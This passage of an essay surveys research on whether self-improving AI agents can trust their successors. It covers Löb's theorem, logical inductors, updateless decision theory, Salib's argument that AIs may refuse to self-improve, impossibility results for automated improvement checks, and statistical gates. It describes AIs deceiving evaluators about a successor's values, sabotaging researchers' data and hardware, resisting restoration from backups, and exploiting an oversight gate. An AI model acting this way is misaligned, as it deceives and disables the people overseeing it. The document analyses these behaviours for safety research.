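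The student also objected that people don't seem to run into this obstacle when they reason, and that MIRI had no concrete example of a working system that did. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids it, but thought that such reasoning couldn't provide enough confidence. For an agent to have a 99% chance of making a billion changes without a serious mistake, the risk per change must be no more than about 1 in 100 billion. Informal judgement is far less reliable than that. A formal proof also falls short if the axioms may be wrong, since nobody can be that sure of a description of the world. But the designers take the risk of wrong axioms only once, whereas errors of judgement can accumulate with every change.

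Fallenstein conceded that she couldn't describe a real self-improving AI that hits the obstacle, because nobody could describe a real self-improving AI at all. She based her case on toy models and on the expectation that a careful system would use something close to formal proof for most of its changes. That expectation has since weakened, partly because of an observation Stuart Armstrong made the same year, reported by Demski and colleagues, that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities.

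## Trusting a successor on probability

An agent that has to prove its successor safe may reject even an exact copy of itself, but few decisions require proof. The parcel program switches to its new route planner if it estimates that the planner is more than 75% likely to work, and it could base that estimate on tests, past experience and partial analysis of the code. An agent can therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle by relying on probability, provided that it can have well-founded confidence in a successor more capable than itself.

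### Self-modification as an ordinary estimate

Paul Christiano argues in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that agents need no special theory of successors. He imagines an agent, A, that shares our utility function, U, and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we can. A is considering an outcome in which another agent, B, exists, which might be a new design or A itself after further observations. The expected value of U if B exists is one more quantity to estimate, so A's estimate won't be predictably too high or too low. If B also maximises U, A will recognise that B's existence tends to be good. If B has a fault that a competent person would suspect, A will suspect it too.

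On this view, deciding whether to self-modify is an ordinary decision under logical uncertainty. Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they could leave it to a human-level AI. He would rather work on other parts of AI safety.

One objection is that a long series of changes requires far more confidence than ordinary decisions do, because errors add up. Christiano answers that an agent with accurate beliefs and our values would already demand as much confidence as the stakes justify. Such an agent might become so cautious that less careful competitors overtook it, but he thinks a human-level AI could do the necessary reliability engineering about as well as people could do it in advance. He also expects tens of major changes, not billions, since ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times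 as efficient and leave the original design obsolete.

He also thinks the most dangerous kind of error is rare. To go unnoticed, a fault must change the program's goals while leaving its behavior almost exactly as intended, and ordinary bugs seldom do that. The old version can also watch the new one at work. When a change improves ability only slightly, the old version can consider the new one's arguments and judge its finished work.

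Another objection is that if designers leave out a valid pattern of reasoning, the first AI may regard that pattern as a mistake and design successors that reject it too. Christiano doubts that the omission would last, because an agent that wants to predict well will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. He points out that people trust their own judgement as far as experience has shown it to be reliable, without an axiom of self-trust.

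### Past judgements as evidence

In Christiano's view, an agent should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise peers. A peer's opinion is evidence, possibly strong, but new considerations can outweigh it.

Suppose an agent thinks a change is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then learns that an earlier version of itself, which is right 90% of the time, judged it safe. The agent should now think the change is 90% likely to be safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then finds a test result that is 20 times as likely if the change is unsafe, and that is independent of the earlier version's mistakes. The odds that the change is safe fall to 9 to 20, a probability of about 31%. The agent can therefore trust its earlier judgement and still overrule it. The proof-based agent in the previous section could not trust its successor partially, because a rule that everything its successor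 proves is true allows no exceptions.

The same attitude makes self-referring sentences much less of a problem. Suppose an agent finds that it assigns a probability of 49% to the sentence "I assign this sentence a probability below 50%". The sentence is then true, so the agent comes to believe it. Its earlier probability was a reasonable opinion that it revised after learning more.

Christiano admitted that it was unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what form that knowledge takes. He accepted that reasoning about oneself might be a good test case for theories of logical uncertainty, but he didn't think this was why MIRI studied it. But in the exchange with reviewers that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI described reflective reasoning as a special case of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. It defended using logical sentences on the grounds that they were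 the simplest formal setting for toy models of such reasoning. Both sides thus saw reflective reasoning as the same kind of problem, but they disagreed about whether anyone needed to work on it early.

### Which premises an overseer can confirm

The argument assumes that the agent shares our values and that its estimates are accurate. A more capable agent makes better estimates, so the argument is stronger from the agent's perspective, but the overseer finds both assumptions harder to confirm.

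Accuracy is the easier one to test. An overseer can record the agent's forecasts and count how often the events it called 90% likely happened, without understanding how the agent made those forecasts. But checking high-confidence forecasts takes a long record. If an agent's "99%" forecasts come true only 97% of the time, it still has about a one in five chance of getting at most one wrong out of 100.

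An agent's forecasts can be right on average and still be too high for the changes it proposes. Suppose an agent drafts 100 worthless designs and mistakenly rates half of them +10 and half −10. Its average error is zero, but it will propose one of the designs it rated +10. Christiano's agent A would allow for this, since its estimates aren't predictably wrong even for the design it picks. To find out whether a real agent does the same, an overseer should check its forecasts for the changes it actually proposed.

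For some questions, the overseer has no record to check. It can check the parcel program's forecast of tomorrow's deliveries by tomorrow evening, but it may take years to find out whether a successor's existence was good by human standards, and the overseer may not be able to tell even then. The overseer can check the agent's estimates of U only by judging how good the outcomes were. If it can't understand the outcomes, the accuracy of those estimates remains untested, even if the agent predicts other things, such as the weather, well.

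Shared values are harder still to confirm. One method is to ask the model, as in a test question from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) in which a language model is designing its successor and must choose between two options by replying with a single letter. It can make the successor follow the official specification, even if its own preferences disappear from future systems, or it can pass on its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. A model that would really choose the deceptive option has an obvious reason to pick the other letter, so the answer is most informative about models that don't think to hide their choice.

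An overseer might instead rely on the agent's explanation of why the successor is safe. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) doubts that people would resist such an explanation. His example is a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to go along with a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to disagree when a superhuman AI says that an even more capable one is safe.

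Conitzer also considers an AI that wants to consult people but thinks in concepts they lack. He compares this to asking your dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell you whether it wants dinner or a walk, but that doesn't help with the choice of country.

These difficulties bear on Christiano's suggestion of leaving the problem to a human-level AI. Conitzer observes that if people hand alignment research over completely to an AI, building that AI is their last alignment work. Christiano's argument is therefore most useful when the agent is about as capable as its overseers, who can still follow its reasons and score many of its estimates. After that, each agent would vouch for the next. But the whole chain then depends on whether the overseers judged the first agent's values correctly.

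### Löb's theorem and degrees of belief

An agent that estimates its own reliability must have beliefs about its own beliefs, and in a proof system Löb's theorem causes problems for this kind of self-reference. Stuart Armstrong's 2013 post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* examined a version that replaces "provable" with, for example, "at least 90% probable". Under that version, an agent certain of "if I give Q at least 90% probability, then Q is true" would also have to be certain of Q.

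A counterexample comes from a way of assigning probabilities that Christiano and three others devised at a MIRI workshop. Yudkowsky, who was one of them, recalls in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that they spent the week proving that version after version of Christiano's idea couldn't work. A promising version emerged a day after the workshop should have ended. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* discusses the result. The agent knows its own probabilities to any finite degree of precision:

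if P(φ) > a, then P("P(φ) > a") = 1

if P(φ) < a, then P("P(φ) < a") = 1

The agent gives the sentence 0 = 1 probability 0, which is below 0.9. By the lower rule, it is certain that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 0.9. It is therefore certain of "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the agent would have to be certain that 0 = 1, but its probability for that is still 0. So the theorem fails for this agent. A consistent proof system can't rule out a proof of 0 = 1 in the same way, because that would mean proving its own consistency.

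The limit on precision is essential. Let X be the sentence "my probability for X is below 50%". If the agent gave X less than 50%, it would be certain of this, and so certain of X. If it gave X more than 50%, it would be certain of that, and so certain that X is false. Both cases are contradictory, so it must give X exactly 50%. Neither rule applies at that value, so the agent never becomes certain whether its probability for X is below 50%. The usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails for a similar reason, since it needs exact thresholds and the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately. A reader of Armstrong's post asked whether another proof might still establish the theorem, but none can, because there is a probability assignment that violates it.

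Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not show that any particular agent would trust its successors. Christiano's probability assignment is also far beyond what a computer could calculate.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described logical inductors, which a computer can run in principle, though much too slowly to be useful. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes for longer. Each probability works like the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence turns out to be true. By definition, no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. If the tickets for "this planner has a fault" and "this planner has no fault" kept costing 1.10 together, a trader could gain 0.10 each time by selling the pair, so the inductor has to stop making mistakes of this kind.

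Logical inductors also come to trust their later probabilities. Roughly, on the condition that it will give a sentence more than 90% at some chosen later date, a logical inductor gives that sentence at least 90% now. Suppose it now gives 60% to the claim that the new planner has no fault, and expects a week's further computation to move that figure to 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average of those is 60%, so the figure stays at 60% for now. If the inductor were told only that the later figure would be 90%, it would adopt 90% now, even without the discoveries behind it.

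Vinge's principle permits this form of trust, since the later opinions come from more thinking than the present self has done. But the property holds only in the limit, after errors have had enough time to disappear, and does not specify when a particular opinion becomes reliable. It also concerns only opinions that the same procedure will form later, not those of a successor with a new way of learning. An agent could trust such a successor's beliefs completely without sharing its goals.

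### Deciding as if in advance

An agent's decision rule can itself give the agent a reason to self-modify. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads.

If the coin has landed heads, an agent that weighs only what can still happen will refuse to pay, because paying is now a pure loss. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10). An agent that knew it would refuse would therefore rewrite itself beforehand so that it paid.

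Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face, so it pays the $10 without having to bind itself.

In both main versions of the theory, a policy lists one action for every possible observation, and E uses the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything.

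- UDT 1.1 picks the policy π with the highest E(u | my policy is π).
- UDT 1.0 waits for an observation o and picks the action a with the highest E(u | I do a when I observe o).

An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose you ask it to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn and ask again. It knows it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. It presses red whenever it thinks the other press is more than two-thirds likely to be red. At 90%, for example, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green $1. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, so it presses green both times.

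### Two short tiling theorems

In the model that Demski and colleagues use, an action is self-modifying if it forces the agent to respond in particular ways to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a harmless double that looks the same from outside, as when a robot only pretends to alter its circuits with a soldering iron. For any policy π, the effective policy eff(π) replaces each self-modifying action with its double and writes the forced responses into the policy itself. An agent following eff(π) behaves exactly as it would under π, but without modifying itself.

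The researchers assume that the world is fair, which means that utility depends only on this outward behaviour:

if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E(u | my policy is π₁) = E(u | my policy is π₂)

Some such assumption is necessary, because a world could penalize agents for not modifying themselves. The first theorem is that in a fair world, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. For any self-modifying policy π, the effective policy eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π). By fairness, π and eff(π) then have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't modify the agent.

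Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one enormous calculation, so the agent has no later decision to trust. UDT 1.0 comes closer to meeting Vinge's principle because it chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about the others.

An added coordination assumption rules out traps like the red button. If another policy π is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy π\*, then for every observation o the agent must also judge the action π(o) to be at least as good as π\*(o). The red-button agent violates this assumption because it rates a single green press below a single red one, even though pressing green both times is better than pressing red both times.

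The second theorem is that, given fairness and coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some observation o. Then π\*(o) would be self-modifying, and the agent would rate it above every ordinary action. By fairness, eff(π\*) is exactly as good as π\* overall. By coordination, the agent must then rate the action that eff(π\*) prescribes at o at least as high as π\*(o). But that action is ordinary, which contradicts the supposition.

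The researchers are unhappy with this proof too, because it relies almost entirely on coordination. The agent's trust in itself comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not from any feature of its decision procedure. To use the theorem, an overseer would have to establish that the agent never falls into such a trap, which is most of what the overseer hoped to learn from the theorem.

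Fairness also excludes many cases. If electricity costs money, two programs with identical behaviour can differ in value because one uses less electricity. The theorems therefore don't apply to rewriting code to save electricity, which is one of the most ordinary reasons to self-modify. An action in this model also can't install a better way of thinking, because it can only fix particular responses.

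### Trusting a choice without knowing it

A third theorem makes the agent reason about its later decisions. Suppose that on Monday the parcel program could rewrite itself so that it will take route 14 on Tuesday if the roads are icy. The proof that it has no need to do so runs roughly as follows:

1. By a finer version of fairness, the rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite and then taking route 14 on an icy Tuesday anyway.
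2. The best action on an icy Tuesday is worth at least as much as route 14.
3. The program doesn't know which action that is, but it assumes that leaving the choice to a process that picks the best will earn at least the best action's value.
4. It also assumes that what looks best on Tuesday alone will fit with the best ordinary action on Monday.
5. It knows that on Tuesday it will follow UDT 1.0, which picks what looks best. Leaving Tuesday's choice open is therefore at least as good as the rewrite.

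This argument satisfies Vinge's principle, because the program trusts its Tuesday decision without knowing what it will be. But the argument requires a severe limit on self-modification. Each self-modifying action may change only one response and can't force a further self-modification. Demski and colleagues think researchers could relax this limit considerably but not remove it, at least for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it won't have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

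They also criticise the assumption in step 3, which requires the program to know or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and think it almost violates Vinge's principle. The proof also requires probabilities about the agent's own probabilities, which brings back the difficulties that Christiano's workshop tried to solve.

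A more realistic theorem would need to cover agents that are still working out what follows from their beliefs. Logical inductors are the natural starting point, but their early beliefs can be almost anything, so it would be foolish to honour commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues give a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and you first see some practice tosses. If Omega's prediction takes those tosses into account, you should pay whenever the chance of heads appears to be below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. They want an agent that uses what it has worked out whenever doing so benefits it, but they don't yet know how to specify one.

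Demski nevertheless prefers this approach and has lost interest in the Löbian one. He thinks that probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that the techniques they need are less suspect than those in the previous section, one of which produced agents that wrongly believe set theory contradicts itself. He also thinks agents' behaviour is better described as maximising expected value than as proving each action safe. He wants researchers to prove safety properties of a whole system, show that those properties tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents.

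In his project description, he accepts that researchers might completely solve tiling under logical uncertainty and still learn little about when people can trust an AI. The theorems start from an agent with a fixed utility function, and people have no such function to give an AI.

A narrower property might be easier to pass on than a complete set of values. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could guarantee that its AI systems won't help it trample on others. Each system would refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. The paper notes that developers can't yet steer the behaviour of one system reliably, let alone many generations. A lasting guarantee would also suppress people's ability to change a system's goals, which they may need if something goes wrong. And the same technique could make badly chosen or malicious principles permanent.

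### An AI that declines to improve itself

All this assumes an agent that wants to improve itself if it can do so safely. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* gives the usual reason to expect this, which is that becoming smarter probably helps you get more of whatever you want. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear AI systems more capable than themselves because nobody knows how to give such systems the right goals, and an AI considering a more capable successor faces the same danger.

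Copying an AI's reward into a successor may not preserve the AI's goal. Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. If its reward counts only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that reward will count only its own clips and become a stronger competitor for the same metal. The AI could avoid this by having both systems serve a single shared reward, or by retraining itself instead of building a separate system. But during training, the AI may have come to value something that usually went along with the reward, such as bending metal, rather than the reward itself. A successor trained on the same reward might discover that casting clips is quicker and come to value casting. That successor would be an improvement by the designers' measure but a disaster by the first AI's own standard.

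Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have produced it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. This weakens Christiano's claim that faults which change the goal but leave behaviour intact are rare, because training can produce one without any programming mistake, and nobody sees it until the surroundings change.

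To pass on its actual goals, an AI would have to find them among billions of parameters, which people can't do either. Salib expects AIs to acquire abilities in order of difficulty, first understanding the danger, then learning to build a better AI, and only later learning to give it their own goals. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the AIs can influence it, giving people a chance to solve alignment first.

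Salib's evidence is old. He posted the first version in May 2023, and the paper cites GPT-4, which could explain the danger but wasn't very good at machine-learning research. In 2026 Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could. It trained a small one from scratch after a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried many kinds. A small model doesn't threaten the AI that trains it, so this shows ability more than willingness. But Conitzer also thinks that AI already speeds up the creation of new models while people remain responsible for some steps, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib could answer that his argument covers only agents that understand and pursue their own goals, and that people direct the present work. But this would also make his prediction less useful, because developers can keep improving AI with systems that don't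 object.

Even the kind of agent Salib has in mind might risk building a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays as it is, 1,000 with a successor that shares the goal and none with one that doesn't. It should build the successor if the chance of a shared goal is above 10%. If it also thinks there is an 80% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a system that has other goals, it can expect only 20 units from staying as it is, and the threshold falls to 2%. Christiano's agent would make this calculation. Salib's conclusion holds only if the chance of success is very low or the agent would lose little by waiting.

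Competition between AIs could have the same effect as the threat of replacement. Conitzer analyses a game in which each of two players may start recursive self-improvement. Starting it brings a benefit of 1 to the player who does so and an expected loss of 1.5 to both. If the risks add up, starting costs a player 0.5 overall whatever the other does, so neither should start. But suppose the process is either disastrous or harmless regardless of how many players start it, so that a second attempt adds no risk:

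| | Other starts | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| You refrain | −1.5 | 0 |

Each player should now do whatever it expects the other to do. Conitzer has companies and countries in mind, but Salib suggests that AI development may have this structure too, and that AIs could coordinate better than people. They might show each other their code, or predict each other because they are copies. There may also be only one or two of them at first.

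In his account, such AIs would also have reason to stop people from building better systems, and might corrupt researchers' data, insert bugs or damage hardware. An AI that refuses to build its successor for these reasons isn't deferring to anyone. If it later learned how to pass on its goals, it would build the successor, whether or not people wanted those goals.

The most common reply to Salib is that many improvements create no new agent. An AI could learn more about the world, run on faster processors, use a better search engine or train narrow programs as tools. It could also run extra copies of itself and delete each one when it finishes its task. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that an AI could begin with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, which it can still trust. Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper also suggested making changes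 in small steps, checking each one and restoring a backup if something went wrong.

Salib replied that a changed system might not want to be restored, because it would protect whatever goals it then had. He agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but expected them to bring smaller gains. Copies of an AI might compete if each copy's goals refer to itself, and a very large speedup could change an AI's priorities. Building a chip factory would also take long enough for people to notice.

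The backup works only if somebody other than the changed system decides when to use it. Deleting copies after each task limits how far they can drift apart, but only if the copies accept deletion. Faster processors and better tools barely change the AI's goals, and few people would hesitate to accept such upgrades themselves. One reader pointed out that an AI that had made all the safe improvements would be better at judging the risky ones. Salib's pause might therefore begin well above human level, after people had lost much of their chance to solve alignment first.

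## What a test or reviewer can certify about a change

Salib's readers wanted an AI to improve itself in small steps and check each one. Whether that plan is safe depends on how much a check can establish. An ideal check would accept every change that makes the system better and reject all others. Moser and colleagues prove that no automated check can do this for all possible changes if it must always reach a decision.

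### Good if rejected, bad if accepted

In the proof, a program's quality score is 1 if, on input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1. Otherwise its score is 0. The gate, V, is a program that takes the text of an old program and a new one, and always stops with an answer. It should accept the new program exactly when that program has the higher score.

Let the old program, p, print 0, so that it scores 0. Now consider a candidate, q, that works as follows:

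1. It runs the gate V on the pair (p, q).
2. If V accepts q, then q prints 0.
3. If V rejects q, then q prints 1.

| V's decision on q | What q prints | Is q better than p? | V's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | No | Accepts a change that is no improvement |
| Reject | 1 | Yes | Misses an improvement |

Step 1 requires q to contain a description of itself. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists. Because V always stops, q does too, so whatever V decides about q is wrong. The argument works for any V, although q depends on V.

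The argument also works for any other score that depends only on a program's outputs, as long as some program scores higher than another. It doesn't cover improvements in speed alone, because a faster program with the same outputs gets the same score. A gate can still be right about a limited class of changes, such as replacing one sorting routine with another that always gives the same result.

The theorem is close to Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, by which no program can decide for every program whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem nearly restates Rice's, but they value the explicit candidate because it uses the gate much as a real system might use a learned model of its evaluator.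 But a well-known proof of Rice's theorem builds the same sort of program, so the main novelty is the application to self-modification.

A test or reviewer can wrongly reject an improvement or wrongly accept a change that isn't one. The second mistake is more serious, because it leaves the overseer with a worse system than expected, while the first loses only one improvement. A test that rejects every change never makes the second mistake, so safety alone is easy to guarantee. A test that requires proof of improvement, like Schmidhuber's, is more useful. If its proof system is sound, it accepts only real improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them, because a program could list every change the test would accept but no program could list every real improvement. Confirming an improvement may require confirming that the old program never stops and so scores 0.

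### Searching, tossing coins and keeping secrets

An overseer might require only that the gate search a list of proposals and return any one improvement, if the list contains one, rather than judge every candidate. Moser and colleagues prove that the gate can still fail at this, even when it can read the code of the program that generates the list.

Suppose the generator's first proposal is a program that runs the searcher on this same list, prints 0 if the searcher picks it and prints 1 otherwise. Every other proposal is a copy of the old program. If the searcher picks the first proposal, it has picked a program that is no improvement. If it doesn't, the first proposal is the only improvement on the list, and the searcher has failed to return it. Rice's theorem does not directly cover this task, so this result adds more than the first one.

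Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the right answer with a probability of at least two-thirds on every pair of programs. Because it always stops, only finitely many sequences of tosses matter for each pair. An ordinary program could run the gate on every one of those sequences, calculate the probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible.

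Developers could also hide the gate's code from the system that proposes changes. The gate would still be wrong about some candidate, but the system would find it harder to construct one. Moser and colleagues warn that this protection wears off, because the system can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions or from a reviewer's comments. Withholding all such feedback would prevent q's trick, but it would also keep the system from learning which kinds of change are worth proposing.

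The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that always stops with an answer. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But a human reviewer is not necessarily more reliable. A candidate that could predict the reviewer's decision could, like q, be good only if rejected, and a system far more capable than its reviewer is well placed to predict that decision.

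### Measured scores and true scores

Real gates limit how long each test may run. Suppose a gate allows each candidate T steps and tests a fixed number of proposals. It can run them all and return the first that beats the old program within the limit. Moser and colleagues prove that this gate never makes a mistake about the time-limited score. The candidate q no longer makes the gate err, because q would have to run the whole gate during its own test. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

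This is encouraging for a weak overseer, because the gate needs more computing time than a candidate gets in its test but doesn't have to be smarter than the candidate. However, the guarantee covers only what the test measures, and Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted changes that makes the system steadily worse.

Suppose a system solves 20 tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each change makes the system fast enough on one of the slow tasks but causes it to get another slow one wrong.

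| Changes accepted | Fast and correct (measured score) | Slow but correct | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The measured score rises with each of the ten changes, so the gate accepts them all, while the true score falls from 20 to 10. Nothing in this example tries to deceive the gate. The example is constructed, and nobody has shown that ordinary changes behave this way, but it proves that drift can occur even when a gate applies its own standard correctly.

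Moser and colleagues recommend retesting periodically with a longer limit. After five changes, a longer test would show the system scoring 15 where the original scores 20, provided the overseer had kept the original for comparison. Moser and colleagues do not settle how fast drift could grow if the system adapts to the retesting schedule. A longer limit also can't reveal damage that takes years to appear, which may matter most when a system's goals change.

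Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as well. For an agent that acts in an environment, the gate may have to cover every possible history, and ten possible observations at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ histories. Testers therefore use samples. Sakana AI scores coding agents on benchmark tasks, and developers of game programs play a new version against an old one. With a sample, even the measured score is only an estimate.

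### How small risks add up

Suppose a changed system passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 0.3%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. They can't claim a much lower limit, because a system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials would still have a 37% chance of passing them all.

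A risk that is acceptable for one change may become too high when repeated over many. If each change carries an independent risk r of a serious mistake, the risk of at least one over n changes is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Risk per change | Risk over 10 changes | Risk over 1,000 changes | Clean trials needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 95% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 300,000 |

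The last column gives the number of failure-free trials each change would need for 95% confidence. Fallenstein's target of about one mistake in 100 billion changes would require about 300 billion failure-free trials per change, which explains why she looked to proofs to meet that target.

The total risk stays low if Christiano is right to expect only tens of major changes, each a gain of about 30%. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he adds that developers could save up small improvements and release them together once they total 30%, which he thinks would slow progress by less than a quarter. It would take 27 such releases to make a system 1,000 times as efficient. If each carried a 0.1% risk, the total risk would be 2.7%.

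But each release would have to meet the 0.1% standard, which is harder for a bundle of changes than for any one of them. Christiano replies that related changes tend to fail together, so a bundle of 100 doesn't carry 100 separate risks. In the extreme case, if 1,000 changes all depend on one method of checking with a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the total risk stays at 0.1%.

He also observes that bugs are hardest to exclude when an adversary is searching for them, and that AI design generally has no adversary. The second claim is the weakest part of his case, because the candidate q is effectively an adversary. A system that tries thousands of proposals until one passes may find the gate's weak points without intending to. His assumption is much safer if the developers write the changes themselves.

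### Whether tests carry over to new circumstances

All these figures hold only if the trials resemble the conditions the system will meet later. In October 2013 Yudkowsky argued about this with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of their discussion.

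Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when the trials were independent and came from the same distribution. If 1,000 such trials produced no failures, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. (That is a reasonable best guess, although 1,000 successes don't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%.) But 10,000 simulated trials and one real use don't come from the same distribution. He expected many things to change when a system became far more capable than people, including some that its developers had never been able to vary.

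His example was an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While it can only do this by making them happy, every test shows that it makes people happy. Once it can manufacture smiling faces directly, it does that instead. Its programmers had a long record of its behaviour but drew the wrong conclusion about its goal, though the AI itself never confused happiness with smiling.

Steinhardt called this an "extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". He argued that because the world keeps changing, a system that works only under test conditions will break long before it becomes dangerous, so developers have to make their systems robust for them to be useful. He thought the human brain was robust in this way, since no single part makes its decisions and the rest keeps working when one part is lost. Amodei found it odd that an AI with a detailed understanding of what makes people smile would have such a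 brittle goal. He suggested that many AIs capable of great harm might first make disabling mistakes about the world, so being safe and working at all would tend to go together.

Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but denied that working makes it safe. The experiment with keys and chests that Salib describes supports the denial, since no trial under the original conditions could have exposed the agent's wrong goal.

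More tests of the same kind don't help in such a case. Suppose 2% of the situations a system will meet are of a type missing from its tests, and it fails in half of them. Its failure rate is then 1%, however many tests it has passed. An upgrade may create the new situations, because a more capable successor has options that its predecessor never had. Steinhardt's argument gives some protection against a planner that breaks when the maps change, but less against a successor that copes well with every change and uses its new options for the wrong purpose.

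### Errors in beliefs and errors in values

Yudkowsky thought that errors in values are harder to correct than errors in beliefs, because "reality bites back" only when beliefs are wrong. An AI that believes things fall upward will make bad predictions, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. If a fault made it update in the wrong direction on all evidence, it would soon stop functioning. But if a fault alters a tenth of its utility function, no prediction fails as a result, and the rest of the function gives the AI no reason to reverse the change.

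Steinhardt replied that an AI could learn its values much as it learns its beliefs. Designers would write a rule for inferring what people want, and the AI would apply it to the evidence. A fault in the AI's reasoning would then damage its beliefs as well as its values, so it would be noticed in the same way as any other fault that damages its beliefs. He pointed to programs that inferred from a person's driving how much the driver preferred smooth roads to bumpy or slippery ones.

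Yudkowsky noted that people had already sorted the roads in that example into types. He doubted that an AI would form the right categories for harder questions, because it could predict well without them. An AI predicting what people will approve of needs a category that includes the things they approve of because somebody has fooled them. Steinhardt thought a good predictor would separate the reasons for approval, one of which would be what people really want. He conceded that the AI might treat this as one concept among a thousand, with no special influence on its actions.

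Steinhardt and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Steinhardt agreed that information about the world can't by itself tell an AI what to value, so something has to connect its values to feedback. In practice that feedback comes from people, who can correct only the mistakes they recognise. Steinhardt's approach therefore works best on questions people can judge, such as which road is smoother. Developers have since moved closer to his approach, training language models on human judgements instead of writing out values by hand. Yudkowsky's worry still applies to a system far more capable than its overseers, because their feedback may reward whatever looks good to them.

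Yudkowsky wanted to prove that each change could be expected to improve an AI's reasoning about the world, so that the risk of error would not grow with every change. He thought logic was a poor fit for the outside world and expected the AI to reason about it with probabilities, so he did not want proof to replace all testing. Steinhardt drew the opposite lesson from the complexity of the problem and preferred not to rely entirely on theorem-proving.

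### A gate with an error budget

Statisticians can limit accumulating risk by making later tests stricter. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a "Statistical Gödel Machine", which replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. Another program proposes changes, and the gate compares the old and new versions on the same test cases. It scores each comparison between −1 and 1, with positive numbers favouring the new version.

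The simplest acceptance rule subtracts a safety margin from the average gain. With n independent comparisons and an allowed error probability α, the gate accepts if

average gain − 2 × √( ln(1/α) / 2n ) > 0.

If the new version is no better than the old one, it passes the test with probability at most α. At α = 2.5%, a measured gain of 0.1 needs 738 comparisons to pass, and a gain of 0.05 needs about four times as many.

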